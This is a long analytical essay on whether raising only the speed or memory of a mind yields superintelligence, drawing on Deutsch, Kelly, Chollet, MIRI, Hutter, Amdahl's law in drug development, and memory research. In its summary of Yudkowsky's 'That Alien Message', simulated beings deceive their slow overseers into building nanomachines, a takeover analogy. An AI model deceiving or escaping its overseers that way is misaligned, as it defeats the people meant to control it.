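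A year earlier, Finney had asked the list a similar question about a computer that finishes every calculation instantly. The few people who replied thought they might need only days to write an intelligent program for it, but Finney could not see where he would start. One option was to run Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of self-copying programs, until something clever evolved. Finney expected this to produce "a real mess" that would take years to study. Human-level minds might be talking to one another in it without anyone outside noticing.

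A search also needs a way to recognise success. Bostrom pointed out that with unlimited computing power one could try every possible program, but a person could not judge them all, and judging them automatically would require a formal test of intelligence. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, would not work, because the search would find a network that could answer only those questions. Sandberg thought it seemed "to take AI to recognize AI". Programs that evolved by competing with each other could avoid the need for a judge, but he expected their intelligence to work only in their own world.

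Copying natural evolution would not guarantee success either. Bostrom gave up the idea that it would certainly lead to AI, noting that there are something like 10^18 habitable planets and that intelligent life is known on only one. He still thought a strategic game in a simulated world would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a model of the early Earth.

A million-fold speed-up barely helps an unguided search. A million is about 2^20, so a searcher who could previously try every program of a given length could now, in the same time, try every program 20 bits longer, which is two and a half characters of ordinary text. If the algorithm on Bostrom's envelope is 200 characters long, a fast mind will find it only if it understands intelligence well enough to rule out nearly all the alternatives in advance.

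Infinite speed would differ in kind from any finite speed-up. Finney quotes an argument by Bostrom in which an ordinary computer sends a program to an infinitely fast one and waits a second for a report that the program has stopped. If no report arrives, the program never stops. The pair would thus solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can solve for every program. Bostrom doubted that such a machine was logically consistent, although a contradiction arises only if it must also answer questions about machines like itself. A mind running a million times faster, by contrast, could compute only what it could already have computed slowly, given enough time and storage.

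### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks the dog analogy does not apply to people. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that human brains are universal computers, so their only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Even if love or mathematical insight depended on specialised brain tissue, an artificial device could compute the same signals and send them to the rest of the brain.

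The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch wrote that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. On this view, a human mind with more speed and memory could have every ability that a quality superintelligence would have.

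Patel described a cat that learns to open a door by jumping on the handle, and suggested that it had formed and tested a theory. Deutsch attributed such behavior to very sophisticated programs in the animal's genes, which would lead the next animal to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He said that telling a story requires creativity and that animals cannot do it. *Book review the beginning of infinity* summarizes his position as follows: a creature either can create explanations or cannot, and having this ability removes every limit.

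Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human mind. On this view, an ape's brain has adequate hardware but lacks the program. Damien Sullivan had taken the opposite view of dogs in 1997, writing that a dog will not discover general relativity because its hardware limits it. The disagreement hardly matters for a dog that gains only speed, because speed gives it neither a new program nor a bigger brain.

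Several commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that computing something is different from understanding it. One said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function without understanding the result at all. Another imagined teaching his kindergarten self the symbol manipulations behind an advanced piece of physics. The child could perform every step, but would not know what the steps were for and could not work them out again after forgetting them.

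alanf, a commenter who defends Deutsch, replied that being a universal explainer is more than being a universal computer. This is a fair reading of Deutsch, and it deals with the notebook example, but it also weakens his case. Turing's work shows that a universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. It does not show that a mind which can run any program can also find, or understand, any explanation. For that Deutsch relies on the claim that any other limit would be arbitrary, which in the reviewer's paraphrase amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. But a limit on how many ideas a mind can hold together at once would not be supernatural, and human working memory has one.

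Deutsch could answer that more memory would remove it. The commenter with the kindergarten example similarly thought that he might come to understand anything if engineers enlarged his brain slowly enough for the additions to become part of his mind, but that external tools would not have the same effect. If he is right, Deutsch's claim applies less well to a mind that gains only speed, because its notebooks are external tools.

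### Unlimited time on hard problems

People differ in reasoning ability, which raises the question of how much of the difference extra time could make up. Finney argued in 1996 that an average person would never produce general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he thought. He suggested giving an average person hard problems from Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with no time limit. He worried about cheating and reported no results.

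Psychologists give some reasoning tests, such as Raven's matrices, without a time limit, and people's scores still vary widely. So thinking speed cannot be the only difference between them. For Finney's question, the most important comparison would be whether low scorers catch up when the time limit is removed, since everyone's score could rise while the gaps stayed the same. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because someone who leaves the hardest problems unsolved may have reached the limit of his ability or may have lost interest. An afternoon's test is also weak evidence of what he could do with a century of study.

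Such a test could reveal little about larger gaps. It cannot measure ability beyond the human range, because the people who wrote its problems already know the answers, and a dog cannot take it at all. Matrix problems are also small, so solving them would be weak evidence that an average person could invent a new physics, which requires finding the right question as well as the answer.

Sullivan disagreed with Finney about relativity, arguing that a person of normal or slightly above-average ability might discover it. He blamed poor schooling for low expectations. As evidence, he said he had learned algebra in fifth grade and calculus in eighth. But this is an example of one unusual pupil learning what others had already invented.

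Patel pressed Deutsch on the same point. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in one literacy survey scored at the lowest level, at which people cannot total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that in so large a group the cause must be software, meaning knowledge, culture and interests, and that these people could learn quantum computing if they acquired the right background. Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQs he said correlate at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might lead adoptive parents to treat both twins alike. This reply is weak because he named no such trait. His better reply was that genes can shape software as well as hardware, and that a genetic starting point need not be permanent. The twin correlation shows that something makes twins alike, but not whether centuries of effort could change it.

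### Equipment and architecture

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" hold that a faster or larger version of the same cognitive architecture has more speed, memory and knowledge, but no new kind of thinking. They also hold that an answer people could not understand, however long they studied it, would not be intelligent at all.

A mind that outperformed everyone because of its equipment would still count as superintelligent by Good's standard. The claim about answers that nobody can follow is harder to defend, because a proof in calculus is just as good even though no dog will ever follow it.

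A commenter on Deutsch's argument replied that limits of quantity become limits of quality, because they restrict which theories a mind can consider. This is persuasive for memory, but less so for speed, which affects only how soon a mind reaches an idea. Still, the delay can be so long that the mind never reaches the idea in practice. Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 of minds whose basic concepts human brains "could only simulate through billions of years of labor", and he thought the possibility of such a simulation made no practical difference. At a million times human speed, a billion years of labour would still take a thousand years.

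Vinge partly agreed with both sides in a debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He wrote that uploads that gained only speed "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would leave them within "the compass of the original blueprint". But he added that, to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist.

The gap between people and other apes is the main evidence that a new kind of thinking can appear at all, but the causes of that gap are disputed. *New report*, an outline of a later paper by Yudkowsky, says that most of the difference between modern humans and the earlier *Australopithecus* was probably better software. It also raises the question of how much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge. If most of the lead comes from the one-time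 gain, it is poor evidence that another jump of the same size is possible beyond human intelligence.

*Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (Chae, 2026) proposes that superintelligence would be a sudden change of state, like a phase transition in physics. Chae models a mind as a large system of interacting parts. The system counts as superintelligent if a substantial fraction of the disturbances in it fade very slowly, however large it grows, while its overall activity stays stable. Chae supports this proposal with numerical work on the model, but the definition includes no test of what the system can accomplish.

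Even on Chae's account, speed would not cause the transition, because the transition depends on how strongly the parts of the system act on one another, and a faster dog's mind has the same connections as a slower one. If a system follows the equation dx/dt = F(x), running it s times faster gives dx/dt = s·F(x), so every disturbance dies away s times sooner. Fewer disturbances are then slow by an outside clock, but nothing changes by the mind's own clock.

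## A fast mind developing a drug

A person who thinks a million times faster can spend what feels to her like centuries on problems that thought alone can solve, such as proving theorems. Her speed helps less in developing a medicine, because much of that work is waiting to see what a chemical does to living things.

Researchers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, modify the compound until it is potent and stable, and test it on cells and animals. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then read the evidence and decide whether to approve the drug.

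For the sake of the arithmetic, suppose that a successful programme takes ten years, with three spent thinking and seven spent waiting. Real programmes vary widely, and most drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

| Stage | Thought (months) | Waiting (months) | What the wait is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 8 | 4 | Cells |
| Finding and refining a compound | 12 | 12 | Chemical reactions and cells |
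| Animal tests | 3 | 9 | Animals |
| Phase 1 | 3 | 9 | Volunteers |
| Phase 2 | 4 | 14 | Patients |
| Phase 3 | 5 | 25 | Patients |
| Approval | 1 | 11 | Regulators |
| Total | 36 | 84 | |

Regulators do a great deal of thinking, but it counts as waiting here because the fast thinker cannot do it for them.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers meet the same problem when they speed up one part of a machine and leave the rest alone. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain. Let T be the time that the whole job takes, p the fraction of it that goes on the part to be improved, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. The improved part used to take pT and now takes pT/s. The rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

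speed-up = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the drug programme, p is 0.3. A mind ten times faster finishes in 7.3 years, and a mind a million times faster finishes in seven years and 95 seconds, a speedup of about 1.43 over the original ten years. Going from ten times to a million times saves less than four months. Even infinite speed could not raise the overall speedup above 1/(1 − p), which is also about 1.43.

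The result changes if better reasoning also removes some of the waiting. If seven years of waiting become two, the fast thinker finishes in two years, a fifth of the original ten. An ordinary team with the same two years of waiting would need five. Faster thinking saves three years in either case, but that is 60% of a five-year programme and only 30% of a ten-year one.

Most of the waiting in the table involves people. Even if the fast thinker eliminated every wait for chemicals, cells and animals, 59 months of waiting would remain, and the programme would finish only about twice as fast. To finish in two years, she would also have to cut those 59 months to 24. The dispute over fast science is therefore largely about how much waiting thinking can remove, which in medicine is mainly waiting for patients.

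### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on the blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced machines. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

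His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how the body works by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't yet contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider.

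Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would accelerate science and even ask questions no person would. He shows that some waiting is unavoidable but doesn't estimate how much. The remark about physicists is also too strong, because published results can support a theory nobody has thought of yet. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that shares Kelly's emphasis on data, lists what Einstein had to work with: Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light. Other physicists had access to the same material.

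### More experiments at once

*Think Twice* (2013), the fullest reply to Kelly, proposes four ways to get experimental results sooner. Researchers can run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose better ones. One machine it describes tests 1,536 compounds at once, using only 23 billionths of a litre of each.

Running experiments in parallel can replace a sequence of them, though it cannot shorten any single experiment. Suppose chemists improve a compound over ten week-long rounds, testing four possible changes in each round and keeping the best. They could instead make every combination in advance and test them all in the same week. That would take 4¹⁰ compounds, or about a million, in 683 batches on a machine of this kind. A large warehouse of such machines could do it. Twenty rounds would require about a trillion compounds, and the chemists would be better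 off waiting for the result of each round.

Enrolling more patients can also shorten some human trials. If a trial needs 1,000 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 2 per cent of its patients have one each year, it will take about five years with 10,000 patients and one year with 50,000. But a one-year trial cannot show what the drug does in its fifth year of use, however many people take part. The larger trial also exposes five times as many people to a drug that may not work.

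The Covid-19 vaccines show how much the waiting in drug development can be shortened. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December. Thinking a million times faster about the design would have saved only those few days. The rest of the process took eleven months, far less than usual, largely because stages overlapped, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and infections were so common that a trial of 30,000 people produced results within months. These conditions don't hold for most diseases. The quick design also depended on years of earlier research into related viruses.

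Intelligence should help most in choosing better experiments. *Think Twice* suggests that a greater mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It points out that the ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons but apparently never made one, and that people had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells. In both cases, people lacked the idea. But these examples are a selective sample, since we know of them only because the idea later turned out to be possible to find without new data. Far more problems than these could not have been solved without it.

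Choosing better drug candidates would reduce the number of failures. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company tries ten on average for each success, and if one in two succeeds, it tries two. The successful candidate still takes as long to develop, but a company that tries candidates one after another gets to it much sooner.

### Simulated cells and old data

A computer can run a model of a cell as fast as its hardware allows, so simulation might reduce the wait for real cells. But Kelly (2017) argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. As modellers add detail, the simulation slows down until it is slower than the real process. They must also check the model against real cells, which still takes as long as the cells take to respond. Kelly allows that simplified models are useful for narrowing down the most promising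 options.

A model can omit many details and still predict accurately. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead with a model that omits almost everything about the Moon except its mass and motion. But nobody yet knows which details a model of a cell can safely omit, and a drug may fail because of a reaction in an organ that the modellers did not include. *Think Twice* makes the more modest claim that once experiments have confirmed part of a model, a fast mind can use that part at its own speed, so it has to wait only once for each fact, however often it uses it.

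Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment, for example, can take months or years, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can usually predict one in minutes. But AlphaFold learned to do so from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined over several decades. Kelly's critics can cite the experiments AlphaFold saves, though Kelly could reply that it needed many earlier ones.

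Drug companies already reduce waiting in a similar way. A company with a new drug for high blood pressure can usually win approval by showing that it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes. Regulators accept this because long trials of earlier drugs linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. A fast mind that found an early sign that a dementia drug works might shorten every later dementia trial by years, but someone would first have to run a long trial to confirm that the sign was reliable.

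### Bodies, cultures and coins

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, made a deeper objection in an essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Kelly thinks a mind needs the world to get results, but Chollet thinks intelligence itself depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing. He wrote that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent "merely by tuning its brain", just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

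Chollet's evidence includes children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language. He also doubts that a newly created human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, or survive for more than a few days. These examples concern how a mind develops, so they are more of a problem for an AI that starts from nothing than for an emulated adult who has already had a childhood and an education. MIRI adds that people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them for, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. Drug research depends even less on having a body, because robots already handle many of the liquids. The fast thinker could operate them remotely, though they would seem extremely slow to her.

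Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over every possible problem. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI answers with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent. A forecaster who considers every sequence of tosses equally likely still says 50 per cent. Averaged over all possible sequences, Laplace's rule has no advantage, but it does much better in a world where some coins are biased. The theorem would be a serious obstacle to medicine only if chemistry had no patterns, in which case human chemists could not learn it either.

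Chollet argues more directly from human geniuses. If brains were the main limit on what people can do, he says, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone thought impossible and take over the world. MIRI replies that no genius has had a brain 10,000 times faster than normal, and that all human brains share nearly the same design. The differences between people are therefore a poor guide to what a much faster mind could do. This reply weakens Chollet's evidence, but it does not show that such a mind would achieve much more.

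### Data from a game and data from a patient

MIRI's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without records of human games, and surpassed what people had learned about it over centuries. *Limits to Learning* explains why this may not carry over to other subjects. AlphaGo Zero could generate almost unlimited real games by playing against itself, but a drug developer can't get equivalent data by simulating patients.

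According to *Limits to Learning*, the scaling laws for language models express the same limit. These formulas predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it learned from, and beyond some point more data helps far more than a larger model. The essay offers readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. A drug developer should probably take the papers, because they would include the results of trials that take a long time to run, however intelligent the developer is.

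The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because scaling laws describe particular kinds of neural network. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models need, so the amount of data a task requires depends partly on the learner. MIRI similarly argues that even if a mind needs some experience, it doesn't necessarily need a great deal, or need three decades rather than three days to get it.

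MIRI roughly estimates that AI research might progress only 50 times faster if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster and they still had computers to work with. It estimates that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead would probably speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

MIRI expects the sped-up researchers to run smaller experiments, which need less computing power and finish sooner. By Amdahl's law, a gain of 50 would mean that thinking takes up 98 per cent of the time, and a gain of five would mean that computing takes up 80 per cent. Both cannot be true of one fixed list of tasks, but they can be if people change how they work when one resource becomes plentiful. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Drug developers have less freedom to make such substitutions, because regulators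 largely decide what evidence they must provide.

### More reflection, less information

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes the speed of an agent from the speed of its environment. If both speed up equally, the interaction between them doesn't change. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision and can make better decisions, as long as it can process all the information. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation but receives less information per thought. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve its decisions, but he suspects that a mind can do only so much with limited information.

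Suppose the screening machine delivers 1,536 results once a day. For a mind running a million times faster than normal, a day lasts about 2,700 years, so she has nearly two years to think about each result. Most of that time is probably useless to her. If she were only 1,000 times faster, she would have 2.7 years between deliveries, which is already plenty for studying a batch and planning the next one. Past that point, a second machine would help more than a further increase in speed.

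Hutter notes that many learning algorithms also improve with more computation but level off before they reach the best possible answer. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses, a player who already plays perfectly gains nothing from further thought.

### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks this limit is much further away than people assume. He made the case in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. Over the next ten years, physicists work out that it may be a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture supports this theory and shows that some of the objects are moving. After the third, the physicists have to make a major correction,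 but from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens who are simulating the human world on a computer. People learn the aliens' psychology, get access to their internet and trick an alien into mixing vials of the alien equivalent of proteins, which assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years in the people's time and three days in the aliens' time, so the people think about 60 billion times faster.

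Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible theory by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's. His theoretical argument is that one bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty ideal bits would therefore be enough to single out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a short video contains millions of bits.

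To come close to that limit, a mind would have to consider every hypothesis that a computer could express and weight each one by its simplicity. This ideal method, Solomonoff induction, requires infinite computing power. Even a million-fold speed-up extends an unguided search only slightly. The story's plot also supports Kelly more than its moral does, because the people learn a great deal from the aliens' own experiments and need an alien laboratory to make their proteins.

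In 2023 the blogger titotal examined the claim about the apple and produced images of an apple and some grass without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. Three frames are consistent with infinitely many laws of physics and contain no sign that gravity weakens with distance.

Arithmetic supports this objection. Three frames give three positions of the apple, which are enough to estimate its acceleration once but too few to check whether that acceleration is constant. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by less than one part in a billion, which is under a millionth of a millimetre over a one-metre fall. If each webcam pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is less than a millionth of a pixel, too small to see.

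But Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would have the hypothesis, not that the video would confirm it. His defenders argue that general relativity might seem natural to a mind that had thoroughly explored the mathematics of curved space, and that a real video contains much more than an apple. However, the mind would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera at a piece of fruit on a planet, and these facts may take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

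Existing software offers little support for the claim. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, one participant discusses a program whose designers told it to look for constant quantities and then gave it a problem where that advice was useful. The participant adds that noticing the right hypothesis is a large part of the work. The next commenter agrees that the program does not support the claim and calls the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

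Medicine is a less favourable case for a fast mind than physics, because describing a human body takes far more information than stating the laws of physics. The genome alone contains about six billion bits, and knowing all of it is not enough to predict what a new compound will do to the liver. A mind could infer that effect from existing data only if the data already contained some information about it.

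Researchers could test how well existing data predict whether a drug will fail. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes testing machines for superintelligence by looking for creative insights like those that led to relativity. A similar test for medicine would give a system only the data that existed before a certain date and ask it which of the drugs then entering trials would fail. If it were nearly always right, many of those trials would have been unnecessary. Trials in patients would still be needed if it did no better than the companies that ran them.

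## People with extraordinary memories

A few people have had memories far better than their other abilities would suggest. Their cases are the closest thing to a human experiment in raising one faculty alone. Most involve long-term memory, which stores facts and events for years. Working memory probably matters more for reasoning, and there is no well-documented case of a person with ten times the usual capacity.

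### Solomon Shereshevsky

Solomon Shereshevsky was a Moscow newspaper reporter who never took notes. His editor found this odd and sent him to a psychological laboratory, where the psychologist Alexander Luria began tests that continued for about thirty years. Luria recalls in *The Making of Mind* that he could find no limit to how much Shereshevsky remembered, or for how long. According to a 1968 review in *The New York Review of Books* of Luria's book about him, Luria sometimes asked without warning for a list of words from 15 or 16 years earlier, and Shereshevsky always recited it correctly.

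To memorize a list of words, Shereshevsky turned each word into a picture and placed the pictures along an imaginary street. To recall the list, he walked down the street in his mind. He once left out an egg because he had put it in front of a white wall and did not notice it. He also had synaesthesia, a condition in which one sense triggers another, so a word could have a taste and a weight that helped him check his recall.

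These pictures made reading difficult. When he read that a man was leaning against a tree, he saw a linden surrounded by woods. When he then read that the man was looking into a shop window, he had to move the scene to a street and start again. Poetry was worse, because the image from one phrase clashed with the image from the next. He struggled with words such as "infinity" and "nothing", since he understood only what he could picture. He once memorised a table of numbers whose rows began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6 without noticing the pattern.

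Shereshevsky's vivid images may have caused both his good memory and his trouble with abstract thought. Luria's evidence fits this explanation at least as well as the one many writers have accepted, that his memory damaged his capacity for abstraction. If the images were the cause, someone with an equally large memory but weaker imagery would not have this trouble. The images also helped him reason about anything he could picture. Luria found that Shereshevsky solved such problems faster than people with normal memories, and that he caught contradictions in stories that the writers had missed.

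The evidence for Shereshevsky's recall is strong, because Luria repeated the surprise tests over many years and a colleague, Aleksey Leont'yev, published separate results in 1931. The evidence about his thinking is much weaker. Luria never gave him an intelligence test, and *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013) reports that Luria's book only briefly discusses some of the results on problem solving. The full file is still in Luria's archive. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books noticed that Shereshevsky described his mind in the kind of figurative language that was supposed to baffle him, and that he claimed a good grasp of economic affairs. His difficulties may therefore have depended partly on how well he knew a subject.

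Even the basic facts are uncertain. Mecacci writes that Shereshevsky was born in 1896 and first met Luria in July 1926. According to an article excerpted in *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, Shereshevsky himself said they met in April 1929, when he was 37, but a man born in 1896 would have been 32 or 33. The article also reports that his nephew remembered him as sometimes forgetful and recalled him practising for hours a day before performances. If the nephew is right, Shereshevsky had an extraordinary ability to memorise things on purpose, but he did not automatically remember everything that happened to him.

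### Highly superior autobiographical memory

Some people seem to remember nearly everything that happens to them. In 2006 researchers in California described AJ, a woman who had written to them about her "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting" memory of her own life. Given a date from decades earlier, she could name the day of the week and describe what she had done. Psychologists now call this highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) and have identified almost a hundred people who have it. Unlike Shereshevsky, they use no deliberate technique.

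*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), reviews 20 studies. Eight describe one person each, and the largest includes 33 people with HSAM. Researchers usually use a quiz on public events and another on random dates to select participants, then compare them with ordinary people of similar age on other tests.

| Test | Result for people with HSAM |
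|---|---|
| Events in their own lives a month, a year and ten years ago | Better |
| Events in their own lives a week ago | About the same |
| Matching names to faces | Better |
| Repeating a string of digits | Average in three studies, better in two |
| Remembering the experimenter's anecdotes | About the same |
| Mental imagery, creative thinking, critical thinking | About the same |
| Intelligence tests | Generally in the normal range |

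In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) tested 30 people with HSAM. The HSAM group recalled no more events than the controls after one week, but far more at longer delays, including a month. This suggests that they take in about as much as anyone else and lose less of it. In a separate study of 20 people, LePort and other colleagues exchanged stories with each participant. People with HSAM were later much better than controls at remembering what they themselves had talked about, but no better at remembering the experimenter's stories.

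Their memories are also open to the usual distortions. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people with HSAM three tests of false memory. In one, the researchers presented lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and checked whether participants also remembered a related word that was not there, such as "sleep". In another, they asked about news footage that does not exist. People with HSAM made about as many errors as the controls on both tests. They made slightly more on the third, which introduced false details about events that participants had seen in photographs.

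These studies are too small to show that HSAM has no effect on reasoning. With 20 people in each of two groups, a study would miss a true difference of 7.5 IQ points about two times in three. Talbot and colleagues warn that their conclusion that people with HSAM have otherwise normal abilities depends on treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference. But if HSAM vastly improved reasoning, even studies this small would have found it.

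HSAM may not be a change in memory alone either. In one group of people with HSAM, the average score for obsessive symptoms was 31.75, compared with 33.3 for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This correlation doesn't show whether constantly going over the past preserves their memories or having memories that never fade makes them dwell on the past.

### From seven digits to eighty

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a more controlled case. Faloon, a student with an ordinary memory, was the subject of the experiment. An experimenter read him random digits at one a second. If he repeated them all in order, the next string was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. With more than 230 hours of practice, he raised his digit span from 7 to 79.

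On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped, because he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group could not be a running time, he made it an age or a date. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gives the example of 896, which would not work as a time but could be the age of a very old man, 89.6.

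These codes alone would not have taken him to 80 digits. If he could hold seven items, each a group of four digits, his limit would have been 28. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes how he also arranged the groups in a hierarchy, which he planned before hearing the digits. Another subject invented good codes but no hierarchy, and stopped improving at about 18 digits.

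When the experimenters read him letters instead of digits, his span fell to about six consonants. Even with digits, he almost never put more than four groups together at one level of the hierarchy. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory capacity had not changed. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory quickly enough to pass a test designed to measure short-term memory.

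People with ordinary memories can learn this skill. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes how researchers trained two more people with average digit spans to recall 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates and concrete nouns instead of running times.

Such skills can matter a great deal within one subject. Chase and Ericsson note that a chess master can look at a board for five seconds and then put back nearly all 32 pieces, while a beginner manages three or four. The fast thinker of the earlier sections could use the same approach to compensate for her small working memory. If each skill takes 250 hours, she could learn eight in a working year, or about 7,300 in her 913-year day, provided she did not forget the early ones. But every skill needs something familiar to attach new material to. Faloon already knew about running, whereas someone working on an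 entirely new kind of problem has no such knowledge.

### Training working memory

Mnemonic systems work around the limits of working memory instead of raising them. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tried to raise the limits directly with computer exercises. In a common exercise, a person watches a series of symbols and indicates whether each matches the one shown two or three steps earlier. If working memory limits reasoning, this practice might also improve fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

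Early results from working memory training were encouraging. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies and estimated a gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. Critics objected that many studies compared the trained group with people who had done nothing. Trained participants may try harder on the final test because they expect to have improved. A better comparison group does an equally demanding task that should not affect working memory, without knowing it is the comparison group.

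Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 studies. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their results, which compare trained people with these active control groups:

| What researchers tested after training | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The trained tasks, or very similar ones | About 0.8 |
| Other working-memory tasks | About 0.3 |
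| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | Less than 0.1 |

A later meta-analysis, *Can we enhance working memory?*, combines 33 comparisons with 2,729 people and gives an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.007 standard deviations, or about a tenth of an IQ point. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.8. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not have significantly larger gains in reasoning. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and found that the effect of training on reasoning and other abilities unlike those trained fell to zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

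*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a trial that randomly assigned adults aged 18 to 40 to working-memory training, training in processing speed, or no training. After six weeks, scores on several tests had risen about as much in the untrained group as in the trained groups. Without the untrained group, researchers could have mistaken familiarity with the tests for greater intelligence.

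The trials leave two explanations open. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* suggests that people may only learn strategies that suit certain tasks, as Faloon did, or that reasoning may also need other abilities that the training did not improve. If the first is right, nobody has yet tested the effect of a larger working memory, because training did not produce one. If the second is right, a larger working memory would have little effect unless other abilities improved too.

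### The general factor

The hope for transfer came largely from a correlation. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which psychologists call g. In the simplest model, a person's score on test i, in standard deviations from the average, is

xᵢ = λᵢ·g + sᵢ

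Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, λᵢ is how strongly the test is linked to g, and sᵢ is whatever affects that test alone. If the s terms are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. A memory test with a λ of 0.75 and a reasoning test with a λ of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.6.

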